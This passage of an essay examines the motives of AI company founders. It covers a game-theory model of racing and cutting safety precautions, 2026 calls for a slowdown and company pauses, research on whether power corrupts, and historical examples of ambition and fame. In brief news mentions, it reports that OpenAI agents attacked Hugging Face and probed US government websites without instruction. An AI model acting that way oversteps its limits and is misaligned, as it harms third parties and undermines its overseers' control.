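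A founder's reason for minding a rival's win does not affect this calculation. A founder with no vanity might think there is a 40% chance that his rival would use AGI to become a dictator, which he considers as bad as a disaster. He values the rival's safe win at 0.6, so his e is 0.4. Another founder might trust his rival to use AGI wisely but hate to see someone else get the credit. If he minds enough to value the rival's safe win at 0.6, his e is also 0.4. Both will cut precautions, and an outsider could not tell from their behavior which motive each had.

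The two motives can also add up. A founder with 0.2 of distrust and 0.2 of vanity has an e of 0.4, although neither motive alone would take him past 0.35. He could truthfully say that he is racing because he distrusts his rival, and not mention his vanity, without which he would not have cut corners.

The rival may then respond. This table shows what each combination is worth to a founder whose e is 0.4, assuming the companies are evenly matched again if both cut precautions.

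| | Rival takes every precaution | Rival cuts precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Founder takes every precaution | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Founder cuts precautions | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The founder does better by cutting precautions, whatever the rival does. But if both cut them, each ends up with 0.72 instead of 0.80, and the chance of disaster rises to 10%. Once one company has cut precautions, the level of enmity at which the other will do the same falls from 0.35 to about 0.17, so a founder who would never have cut them first may still copy a rival who did.

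Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. They also found that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is far ahead can be careful, but one that knows it is nearly tied may decide that a small risk will win the race. Amodei writes that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is close to the second case.

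The model leaves out a lot, including that real companies may lose customers or face lawsuits if their products are unsafe, and that there may be more than one winner. Amodei's Race to the Top amounts to a claim that a company gains much less from carelessness than people think. If cutting precautions raised the founder's chance of winning only from 50% to 55%, the founder would not be better off cutting them at any level of enmity up to 1. Amodei's theory could therefore work, but only if staff and customers reward safety enough to make the gain from carelessness that small.

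A founder who races out of distrust, however, should relax if the rival proves trustworthy or drops out, while a vain founder has no reason to. The atomic scientists faced a similar situation. Many had joined the bomb project because they feared a German bomb. In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and he left. Almost everyone else stayed. Rotblat later wrote that the most common reason was scientific curiosity, though some hoped that the bomb would end the war with Japan. Their original fear may have been sincere, but by then they were working for other reasons.

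The heads of AI companies are unlikely to face such a clear test, because a new rival can always take the old one's place. VandeHei says it is unclear whether the reckless people Amodei wants to beat are in China or at OpenAI.

### The calls to slow down

Declining to race might reveal a leader's motive, even if racing can't. In the autumn of 2026, several heads of AI companies said they wanted to slow down.

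Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for it. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the systems then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

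Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries, above all China. Anthropic committed only to the first step, and the other two depend on other companies and governments.

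According to Goertzel, Altman and Musk quickly supported the call for a slowdown, and Hassabis did so more cautiously. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) also reported that the idea was gaining support among the heads of the largest AI companies. President Trump opposed it, saying later that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China.

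On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman made their own proposal, which was to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the laboratories would agree on these limits together and have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

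An agreement like this could do a lot of good, but we can learn very little about a founder from his support for one. In the example above, the race is worth more to both companies when both take every precaution than when both cut them, and this holds at every level of enmity from 0 to 1. A vain founder and a frightened one should therefore both want a limit that binds everyone. Neither has to give up his place in the race, and a company that is already ahead might keep its lead for longer. Amodei himself says one advantage of coordination is that companies could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

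This is encouraging in one way, since it means an agreement could work even among people with bad motives. But it would need inspectors. The founder in the table gains by cheating while the other company keeps its word, so he has reason to sign and then cut corners in secret.

A company that makes such a proposal also gives up nothing until others accept it. Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposes depend on the whole industry, not on Anthropic acting alone. Altman seemed to reject that kind of condition a few days after Amodei's essay. Constantin (2026) reports in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says* that Altman said safety should not depend on what rivals do. By that standard, the best evidence is what each company has done on its own.

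### What it costs to slow down alone

OpenAI stopped training its latest models on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This was its second pause in three months. The first, in July, followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

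OpenAI gave something up by making these pauses, and it didn't wait for its rivals to join in. But both pauses followed embarrassing incidents, at a time when lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down. Almost any executive might have done the same, including one who cared only about avoiding new laws.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain that way. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He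 calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

In a model by the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a much longer slowdown, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The main reason is that Anthropic's other research continues. If researchers spend the six weeks finding better training methods, the model they start in January will be better than the one they would have started in November, which makes up for most of the lost time.

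Lifland's group was more impressed by another of Anthropic's promises. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. The group estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period when AI is rapidly improving itself, it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which the group thinks would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

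All of these figures come from a model of events that have never happened, and Lifland says they are very uncertain. The group also has strong views about what companies should do, but it doesn't seem to have set out to dismiss everything Anthropic did. It gave the company credit for the waiting period, while finding that the more widely reported delay achieved little.

How much a delay helps the world is separate from how much it costs the company. Suppose that starting six weeks late loses Anthropic a billion dollars in sales to a competitor with a newer model, but postpones dangerous AI by only three days. Amodei would still have made a large sacrifice, which would be evidence about his motives, though the small benefit would be a reason to want stronger measures. If the delay cost Anthropic almost nothing, we would learn little about his motives from it, however much it helped.

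Outsiders don't know how much Anthropic gave up, because they can't see whether it was otherwise ready to start in November or was short of chips. One reader of StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, argued that the essay contained other decisions that required large sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from improving the models to making them safe. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic may be able to check claims like these.

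An older example of restraint comes from Anthropic. Amodei says the company had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and held it back partly because it didn't want to start a race. ChatGPT then became one of the fastest-growing products in history, so Anthropic probably gave up a great deal by waiting. But nobody knew at the time how popular a chatbot would be, so the decision is weaker evidence of restraint than it would be if Anthropic had known how much it was giving up.

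Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. That is a reason to look at how often each company holds back over several years, and whether it does so without outside pressure, since a single pause is much easier to explain away.

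When a founder gives up a lot by holding back, that is evidence against the view that the founder wants to win whatever the consequences. But it doesn't easily show whether the founder fears a disaster or wants to be remembered for preventing one.

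## Does power corrupt, or does it attract people who would misuse it?

A founder who means well today may not mean well after ten years in charge. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they feared that, whatever his current intentions, he would keep control of AGI when the time came. The English historian Lord Acton expressed a similar worry in 1887, writing that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely".

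Robert Caro, a biographer of President Lyndon Johnson, thinks power reveals what people were like all along, because they no longer need to hide it. Plato thought the best-governed city would be one whose rulers were least eager to rule, which implies that the people who most want power are the wrong ones to have it.

Suppose a company picks some managers by lottery and promotes others who applied. If power changes people, both groups should start to behave worse, including those who used to be honest. If power reveals character, greedy managers should get worse while generous ones stay the same or improve. If power attracts the wrong people, the applicants should have behaved worse than their colleagues even before their promotion.

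Power could look very corrupting just because it attracts people who would abuse it. If 20% of people would abuse power, and they were three times as likely as others to seek and get it, about 43% of leaders would be abusers even if power changed nobody.

### Losing one's inhibitions

Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, proposed the best-known theory of how power affects people. In their theory, powerful people get more rewards and have more freedom, so they tend to go after what they want, while people without power face more threats and punishment, so they hold back. They therefore expected power to make people more cheerful, more alert to rewards, less restrained and quicker to judge without much thought. A junior engineer tempted to skip a tedious safety check may worry that her manager will find out, while the head of the company may hardly think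 about being caught.

A person with less restraint may also stand up to a bully or give money away on impulse, so losing restraint is not the same as becoming corrupt. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) found that giving people power encouraged helpful acts more than giving them status did, when those acts did nothing for the helper's own status.

Tyler Sabey and colleagues tested the theory in *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025). According to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), their meta-analysis combined the results of more than 400 studies with nearly 270,000 participants, and found that power influences behaviour more through people's feelings than through their thinking.

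Feeling powerful and having power can have different effects. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *权力接近−抑制行为理论*, combined 245 samples and found that people who felt powerful were less inhibited. Holding power made people feel powerful, but it also directly made them more inhibited. One possible reason is that real power usually comes with responsibilities and with people who will notice a mistake.

This matters because many experiments on power rely on priming, in which participants recall or imagine a time when they were powerful but are given no actual power. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) objected that imagining power may differ from having it, and that participants may guess what the researchers expect. Combining many such studies in a meta-analysis doesn't remove these weaknesses.

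Some experiments that try to make people feel powerful have also replicated badly. In 2010 an experiment with 42 people suggested that standing in an expansive "power pose" changed their hormone levels and made them take more risks. When Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the test with 200 people, those who held the pose reported feeling more powerful, but it didn't affect their hormone levels or risk-taking.

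*Cheating at the Top* (Kim and Guinote, 2021) found something similar for dishonesty. The study asked 178 working adults to write about either having power over someone or someone having power over them. The first group rated their feeling of power at an average of 6.0 out of 7, and the second at 2.7. Both groups then reported how many puzzles they had solved, knowing that they would be paid for each one and that nobody would check. Those who had written about having power cheated no more than the others.

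In another experiment, Kim and Guinote randomly chose about half of 141 students to be managers, whose evaluations would determine their assistants' rewards. The managers were slightly less willing than the assistants to excuse dishonest shortcuts. The difference was barely significant, but it is the opposite of what Acton would have predicted.

### What leaders did with other people's money

Bendahan and colleagues recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders, who decided how to divide money between themselves and either one or three anonymous followers in the same room. By default, a leader got 220 points and each follower got 190, and the researchers later exchanged the points for cash. Leaders could instead give up 10 points to make everyone equal, or take 50 extra points, which reduced their followers' total by 60. Some leaders could also take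 150 extra points, which reduced their followers' total by 180.

This table shows the estimated share of leaders who took extra points at the group's expense.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Leaders with the most power were twice as likely to harm the group as leaders with the least. The researchers had assigned power at random, so the difference can't have arisen because greedy people sought more power.

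But the leaders may not have changed. Suppose a student feels too guilty to cheat anyone for less than 100 points. She will turn down 50 extra points but accept 150, even though her conscience hasn't changed. Having more followers also spreads the loss. Taking 50 points from one follower leaves that person with 130, but taking the same amount from three leaves each of them with 170. A leader might find the smaller losses easier to justify without caring any less about other people.

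In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues watched 168 leaders make 15 decisions each. Beforehand, only about 3% of everyone in the study had said that a responsible leader should take extra at the group's expense. All the leaders started with one follower and three options. After five rounds, 72 of them got two more followers, and after another five they got the very lucrative fourth option. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

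Most leaders had said that taking extra was wrong. Among those leaders, 47% of the low-power group never did it in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of the high-power group. The estimated chance that a high-power leader would take extra in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% with more followers, and then to 39% with the fourth option. For the low-power group, it stayed at about 14%.

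Only the second of those increases was clearly more than chance, and it came when leaders suddenly had much more to gain, so temptation explains much of the result. The followers lost the money whether their leader had become a worse person or had only faced a bigger temptation.

Bendahan and colleagues also found that power had a larger effect on leaders with more testosterone. They had expected this, but the finding is based on only 168 leaders and needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

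Other researchers have looked for changes in people who gain power. University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes an experiment in which 206 people heard that they had scored best on some leadership tasks. Only half of them then became the boss of a group, with control over the others' rewards. The researchers concluded that being the boss made people more narcissistic and that this led to corruption. Praise can't explain the difference, because both halves received it. Mead (2018), who led the work, had expected a sense of entitlement to cause more of the harm than grandiosity. However, a questionnaire that people fill in soon after becoming boss may record a passing mood, not a lasting change of character.

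### Does power bring out what was already there?

In 2001 Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh compared "communal" people, who usually think about what others need, with "exchange-oriented" people, who keep track of what they are owed. In some experiments they suggested power subtly, by seating a student either in a professor's chair behind the desk or in the guest's chair in front of it. Exchange-oriented students used power selfishly, while communal students did not.

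In 2012, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported a similar pattern for moral identity, or how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. Power made people act more selfishly if their moral identity was weak, but not if it was strong.

These results would be encouraging for anyone choosing a leader, but they depend partly on priming. Sitting in the professor's chair gave participants no real authority, and DeCelles and colleagues gave some participants a sense of power by having them write about a time they had felt powerful. Bargh's most famous priming result, that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age, failed to replicate in a larger study in 2012. That failure is a good reason to want a large replication of the chair experiment before relying on it, though it doesn't show that the experiment was wrong.

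Bendahan and colleagues gave people real power, and their results fit this idea less well. Leaders who scored high on an honesty questionnaire took less at first, but gaining power worsened their behavior about as much as it did everyone else's. This might mean that honesty offers no protection against growing temptation, but a study of 168 leaders could also easily miss a modest protective effect.

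McClelland, the psychologist who studied the need for power, thought people could want power in two ways. Someone with a personalised power motive wants to beat or dominate others and enjoy the rewards. Someone with a socialised power motive wants to influence others for those people's benefit or for the good of a group. Two football coaches might both love being in charge, but one humiliates players to show who is boss while the other is proudest when a former player becomes a better coach. Joe Magee and Carrie Langner reported in 2008 that the personalised motive was associated with antisocial decisions and the socialised motive with prosocial ones.

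This distinction would be very useful if outsiders could measure it. McClelland's followers considered self-restraint part of the socialised motive, but they often measured it very indirectly, by counting how often the word "not" appeared in a person's stories.

*Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* cites earlier studies in which people with a strong power motive took more risks, made more autocratic decisions and kept more money for themselves. Its own experiment found that arousing this motive could make people more generous, depending on the presence of others. People who want power tend to care about their reputation, so they have reason to be generous when others can see it. A founder's private conduct is therefore better evidence than a public donation that they want power to benefit others.

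### Who goes after power?

In *People with disagreeable personalities*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) tested whether selfish people are especially good at getting power, which would put many of them at the top. They followed up two samples of former students of American universities, one of 457 people and one of 214, about 14 years after the students had completed personality questionnaires. Disagreeable people, meaning those who are quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish, had gained no more power at work than anyone else, even in organisations with a combative culture, while extraverted people had gained more.

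Anderson and colleagues traced this result to two effects that roughly cancelled out. Disagreeable people intimidated their coworkers more, which helped them gain power, but they were also less generous, which reduced their power.

This is only partly reassuring, because disagreeable people were also no less likely than others to gain power, so workplaces were not filtering them out. Anderson and colleagues studied who got power, not how they used it. Founders may differ from the people in these samples, since someone who starts a company doesn't need colleagues to promote them. Being hard to get along with might hurt a founder's chances less than an employee's, although a founder still has to attract staff and investors.

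Kim and Guinote instead studied dominance as a personality trait. In one study, 179 employees rolled a virtual die five times and reported the total. They needed at least 14 to qualify for well-paid extra work, but the researchers had fixed the total at 12. About 35% cheated by reporting 14 or more. Employees in powerful jobs were somewhat more dominant than the rest and more likely to cheat, and dominant people cheated more whatever their job.

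When Kim and Guinote allowed for dominance and prestige, the estimated link between power and cheating shrank by only about a sixth, from just above the usual threshold for statistical significance to just below it. The same thing happened when they asked 500 working adults whether they had broken Covid-19 rules. They suggest that dishonesty at the top may come from the kind of people who get there, but dominance seems to explain only a little of the link between power and dishonesty.

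The evidence that dominant people want power is better. When Kim and Guinote randomly assigned students to be managers or assistants, dominant students enjoyed being managers more and disliked being assistants. The researchers had measured dominance a week earlier, so the job couldn't have caused it.

Whether dishonest people seek a position may depend on what they can get out of it. In 2017 Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang reported that Indian students who cheated in a dice game were more likely to want a government job. In Denmark, where officials have far fewer chances to take bribes, Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found that the more dishonest students preferred the private sector. If this also applies to companies, a founder's job will attract more dishonest people when it offers more power and less supervision.

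### Years at the top

A student who leads three strangers for 15 minutes can earn about $20 and will never have to face them. Someone who has run a company for 15 years has more to gain, but also has to worry about lawyers, journalists and colleagues. The experiments could therefore exaggerate how badly real leaders behave. They could also miss changes that take years, such as a founder gradually dismissing everyone who disagrees or coming to believe flattery.

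Close elections provide some evidence from outside the laboratory, because luck largely decides who wins them. Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig (2014) compared the wealth of Indian parliamentarians with that of the runners-up. The winners' wealth grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster, and the gap was much larger for those who became ministers. This suggests that power lets people enrich themselves over several years, not just in a short game. Like the Swiss experiments, the study can't show whether the winners changed or had more opportunity.

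David Owen, who trained as a neurologist and was Britain's foreign secretary from 1977 to 1979, thinks long periods in power change people. In 2009 he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that some leaders acquire a "hubris syndrome" in office, and they looked for it in American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous 100 years. They listed 14 signs, including contempt for advice, recklessness, excessive concern with image, and treating the nation's interests as identical to one's own. To be diagnosed, a leader must show at least three signs, including one of the five they thought were not part of any recognised personality disorder.

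Owen (2010), in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen*, said that hubris syndrome tends to fade once a person loses power. That would be good evidence that power causes it, because a lifelong personality disorder would remain. But Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, knew of no study that had systematically followed affected leaders, and wrote that their lack of self-criticism often seems to persist.

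Selten supports the idea and wants psychiatrists to recognise the syndrome, but he acknowledges that there is little evidence for it. Leaders with the syndrome are very unlikely to let anyone examine them, so psychiatrists can't easily test whether they would agree on who has it. Owen and Davidson also knew how each leader's career had turned out. A prime minister's decision to ignore advice about a war may seem brave if the war is won but hubristic if it is lost.

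Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by counting words. They think that hubristic leaders increasingly say "we" instead of "I" because they no longer distinguish themselves from the country. *The Hungarian hubris syndrome* (Magyari, Pléh and Forgács, 2022) examined 454 unscripted remarks in parliament by four Hungarian prime ministers. The two who served a second term both used "we" more during it. Its share of their first-person pronouns rose from 23% to 54% for one and from 42% to 57% for the other.

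The 23% comes from only 26 pronouns, so half a dozen different word choices would have changed it a lot. The other prime minister had spent eight years out of office between his terms and returned with a much larger majority. He may have said "we" more often because he was speaking for a larger party. Even if the change in pronouns was real, nobody has shown that it predicts worse decisions.

There is good evidence that people misuse power more when they have more of it, but only weak evidence that years in power damage their character. A proper test would follow the same people from before they gained power, and very few researchers have done this. Selten suggests doing it with successful young politicians and business people. Founders would suit such a study, because thousands of people start companies every year and a few of them become extremely powerful.

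### Choosing leaders by lot

If competition for power favours the wrong people, one answer is to leave part of the choice to chance. Ancient Athens drew lots for most of its magistrates, and Venice chose its doge through alternating rounds of lotteries and votes. Powerful families had so much influence over appointments at the University of Basel that a 1718 law required the university to draw lots among three qualified candidates.

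A lottery makes it harder for a faction to fix the result. It may also keep winners humble, because they know they were partly lucky. *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, 2020) tested this second idea with 864 students in Zurich, in groups of six. In a third of the groups, the top scorer in a general-knowledge quiz became leader. In another third, the researchers picked a leader at random. In the rest, they copied Basel and drew lots among the three top scorers. The leaders then divided money in a game much like Bendahan and colleagues'.

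Berger and colleagues report how many overconfident leaders (those who overestimated their own quiz scores) took extra money at the group's expense. The other figures in this table follow from the overall rates in their statistical model.

| How the group got its leader | Overconfident leaders who took extra | Other leaders who took extra | All leaders who took extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
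| Lottery among the best three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lottery among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

Drawing lots among the best three candidates seems to have made overconfident leaders behave much better, but other leaders behaved worse, so about as many followers lost money as before. Berger and colleagues could still report that this mixed method reduced hubris, because they define hubris as the abuse of power by overconfident people.

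Nobody knows why the other leaders behaved worse. With so few people in each cell, that result could be chance, and so could part of the improvement among overconfident leaders. If both effects are real, a mixed lottery would be useful mainly where most candidates are overconfident. That may be true of founders of large companies, whose earnings forecasts tend to be too high.

The mixed method selected less able leaders. Leaders chosen by the quiz alone answered about seven more questions correctly than their followers, while those who also needed a lucky draw answered three and a half more. That loss of ability might be acceptable if several candidates were almost equally good, but not if one was far better than the rest.

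Nobody appoints a founder, so a lottery can't be used to choose one. But a board could use a lottery to choose a founder's successor from a shortlist of three. This would make it harder for the founder to get a loyal friend the job, though a founder who controlled the shortlist could fill it with friends.

### What to do about a founder

These explanations differ on how much to trust a founder who has behaved well for ten years. If power reveals character, a good record in a powerful job is excellent evidence that the founder can be trusted, and a replacement would be a risk because their character is unknown. If power slowly changes people, the same record is less reassuring because the founder may still change.

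Suppose 20 out of 100 candidates would abuse power from their first day and nobody ever changes. Screeners who look carefully at past conduct reject 14 of the 20, but also wrongly reject 16 of the 80 decent candidates. Only 6 of the 70 who remain, or about 9%, would abuse power. Term limits would achieve little, since each new leader would come from the same pool.

Now suppose all the candidates are decent at first, but each has a 5% chance every year of starting to abuse power. After eight years about 34% will have started, and after 20 years about 64%. Checking their character beforehand would be useless, while a term limit would help a lot.

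Selten wants a worldwide ban on political leaders holding power for more than eight years. According to the British Psychological Society, Owen and Davidson also put most hope in political systems, citing the two-term limit for American presidents. They added that a leader needs self-control, modesty and the ability to be laughed at.

A strict limit on founders' tenure would hurt companies that depend on long projects. If Hassabis had left DeepMind after eight years, in 2018, he would have been gone two years before its AlphaFold 2 system achieved the breakthrough in predicting protein structures for which he shared a Nobel Prize. The evidence that long service corrupts people is too weak to justify forcing every founder out after a fixed term, but it could justify making founders win approval again every few years.

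Checking a founder's character is most useful before the founder becomes powerful, when investors and early employees can still walk away. They could ask former colleagues how the founder treated people who had no way to retaliate. But someone who was scrupulously fair with ten employees and a small budget has never faced a temptation as large as control of AGI, so that record is a poor test of how they would handle one.

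If the job attracts people who would misuse it, making it less attractive to them should help. Strict outside supervision might deter some founders who want to rule, because they would lose a great deal by accepting it, while a founder who wants to build AGI for its benefits would lose little. It might also deter honest founders who value their independence.

Limiting what a founder can do alone would reduce the damage whether the founder changed, was always dishonest or came looking for power. In Bendahan and colleagues' first experiment, most leaders with three followers took extra money even without the very lucrative option, but the group could then lose at most 60 points because of them instead of 180. For the head of an AI company, a similar limit might be a rule that no one person can release a system that has failed a safety test.

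## Can the wish for a good name in history keep a leader honest?

Alexander Hamilton would have rejected Selten's proposal to limit political leaders to eight years in power. In 1788, while Americans were debating whether to adopt the Constitution, he argued in *Federalist 72* that presidents should be free to seek re-election as often as they liked. One of his reasons was that leaders care about how they will be remembered.

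Hamilton called the love of fame "the ruling passion of the noblest minds". He thought it could lead a president to take on long and difficult projects for the public's benefit, but only if he expected to finish them. Suppose a canal would take 12 years to build, but the president had to leave office after eight. His successor might abandon the canal and blame him for the waste, so the president would have good reason not to start it. Hamilton thought the most we could expect from such a president was that he would do no harm.

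Hamilton made a similar argument about worse men. A greedy president who knew when he had to leave would enrich himself as much as possible before then, while one who hoped to stay might behave. An ambitious president facing the same deadline might try to keep power by force. Hamilton also doubted that the country would be more peaceful with half a dozen former presidents "wandering among the people like discontented ghosts".

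Much of this depends on voters, who can refuse to re-elect a bad president. A founder who controls most of a company's votes can stay however he behaves. The hope of keeping his job therefore gives him no reason to behave well, though he might still care about his name.

### Fame in 1776

The historian Douglass Adair developed Hamilton's idea in *Fame and the Founding Fathers* (1974). A reviewer in the New York Review of Books summarizes his argument this way: the leaders of the American Revolution wanted fame for themselves, but they lived in a century when people considered posterity's opinion the real test of a person's worth, so they could pursue their own interest by serving the public.

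They also had a ranking to aim for. *The Spur of Fame* (1966) collects letters between John Adams, the second president, and his friend Benjamin Rush. In their introduction, John Schutz and Adair describe a five-level scale of fame by the English philosopher Francis Bacon, with founders of states at the top and lawgivers just below them. Elsewhere, Bacon gave the highest honour to scientists and inventors who benefited humanity, which would place someone whose AI cured most diseases above George Washington.

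Two people can want fame equally badly and have very different heroes. Bacon's founders of states included Julius Caesar, who did more than almost anyone to end the Roman republic. At a dinner in 1791, Hamilton saw Thomas Jefferson's portraits of Bacon, Isaac Newton and John Locke, and remarked that the greatest man who ever lived was Caesar. Jefferson told this story 20 years later about an old political enemy, so he may have embellished it.

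The letters Adams and Rush exchanged from 1805 to 1813 show a pettier side of the love of fame. Both men complained that Washington, Jefferson and Benjamin Franklin were getting credit that belonged to others, including themselves. They repeatedly told each other to burn the letters, although Schutz and Adair think both knew the letters had to survive for posterity to hear their side.

Fame was probably not their only motive. *The Noblest Minds*, a later collection of essays on Adair's theory, accepts that fame mattered but adds honour, virtue and the cause of liberty. When all of these were reasons for the same action, historians can't easily tell which one led to it.

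### Washington gives up his army

On 23 December 1783, after winning the war against Britain, Washington went to Annapolis, where Congress was meeting, and resigned his commission as commander of the American army. The historian Gordon Wood writes in the Virginia Quarterly Review that many people thought Washington could have made himself king or dictator. Under the protocol that accompanies Washington's *Address to Congress on Resigning His Commission*, he had to bow to the members, who took off their hats but did not bow back.

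A month after surrendering his commission, Washington asked Congress to return it. According to *George Washington Surrenders His Commission to Congress* (2025), by the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, he thought his grandchildren might like to "ruminate upon" it in fifty or a hundred years.

King George III supposedly said that if Washington gave up power, he would be the greatest man in the world. The Library of Congress's *George Washington, "The Greatest Man in the World"?* (2022) traces the remark to the painter Benjamin West, who told two diarists different versions of it in the 1790s. In one, the king was talking about Washington's later decision not to seek a third term as president.

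Wood thinks Washington sincerely wanted to go home but also knew how his resignation would look. Washington spent the rest of his life protecting the reputation it gave him. In the winter of 1784–85, Virginia presented him with 150 shares in two canal companies. He had long dreamed of making a fortune from canals, but he feared that accepting the gift would make him look less virtuous, and he wrote to at least seven people for advice. Jefferson told him that refusing the gift would improve his reputation, so he gave the shares to a college.

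The same concern for his reputation nearly kept Washington from serving the public. When friends urged him to attend the convention that wrote the Constitution in 1787, he worried about breaking his promise to retire and about sharing in an embarrassing failure. Wood says Washington finally went because he feared people might think he wanted the government to fail so that he could take over with the army. If he had expected people to suspect his motives for attending instead, the same fear might have kept him at home.

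Washington's resignation is still the best example of what the love of fame can do, because he gave up an army and became more famous for it. But this depended on what his contemporaries admired. Educated people of his time revered Cincinnatus, who, according to legend, led Rome through an emergency and then went back to his farm. If they had mainly revered Caesar, a man who wanted their admiration would have had a reason to keep the army.

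The standards of the gentlemen whose good opinion Washington wanted also allowed a terrible wrong. Many of them enslaved people, as he did, so his concern for his reputation among them gave him little reason to stop.

### Lincoln's warning

In an 1838 address to the Young Men's Lyceum of Springfield, Illinois, Abraham Lincoln, then 28, explained why ambition might not go on serving the country. He said the leaders of the Revolution had staked their names on proving that people could govern themselves. The world would remember them forever if they succeeded, but would call them fools and then forget them if they failed, so their ambition gave them a strong reason to make the new government work.

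In an 1838 speech, Abraham Lincoln said that the American experiment in self-government had succeeded and that its founders had already taken the glory. He expected new people to appear with the same passion for fame. Many would be content to become a congressman or president, but he thought an Alexander, a Caesar or a Napoleon would not. "Towering genius disdains a beaten path," he said, and nobody could satisfy such an ambition by looking after what others had built.

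Lincoln thought this person might prefer to become famous by doing good, but would start pulling things down if nothing great was left to build. He would seek distinction "whether at the expense of emancipating slaves, or enslaving freemen".

Lincoln relied on the public, rather than this man's conscience, to stop him. He thought the people would need to be united, attached to their government and laws, and generally intelligent. Much of the speech was about mob violence, which Lincoln feared would weaken that attachment and give an ambitious man his chance.

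Lincoln underestimated how much good was left to do. Twenty-five years later he won his place in history partly by emancipating slaves. Inventors also keep opening new fields, such as AI, so a founder can still make a great name by building.

Making AI safe often means looking after what others have built. It can involve testing a colleague's system, fixing small faults or deciding not to release a product. If this work succeeds, nothing goes wrong, and hardly anyone remembers who did it. A founder who mainly wants to be remembered has more reason to launch the product than to test it for another year.

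A founder might follow both of Lincoln's routes to fame, building up and pulling down, by creating an extraordinary technology that weakens the governments and courts that could hold him to account.

### Madison's alternative

James Madison offered a solution that relied less on trust in *Federalist 51*, a few weeks before Hamilton wrote about fame. He wanted the people who ran each branch of government to have both the legal power to resist the other branches and a personal motive to do so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He admitted that needing such safeguards might reflect badly on human nature, but added that no government would be needed "if men were angels".

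Suppose a president tries to spend money without the Senate's permission. A vain senator who cares nothing for liberty may still resist, because the Senate's power is also his own. Unlike the check in Hamilton's argument, this one works even if neither of them wants to be remembered for anything good. It also works immediately, whereas later generations may take fifty years to judge a president.

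Competition between AI companies seems a weaker check than Madison's system, even though Altman, Musk and Amodei are ambitious rivals who distrust one another, as in that system. The head of one AI company usually can't stop another from releasing a dangerous product the way a senator can block a president. He can sue, complain or lobby for new laws, but he may find it easier to build his own product faster.

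Rivals are more useful for exposing a founder than for stopping him. The public knows what OpenAI's founders wrote in 2017 largely because Musk sued his former partners. To stop a founder at the time, someone inside or outside the company needs the power to overrule him.

### Lesseps and Carnegie

Business founders who care about their reputations have done both great harm and great good. Ferdinand de Lesseps, a retired French diplomat, opened the Suez Canal in 1869 after prominent engineers and politicians had said it would fail. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson tell the rest of his story in *Power and Progress* (2023).

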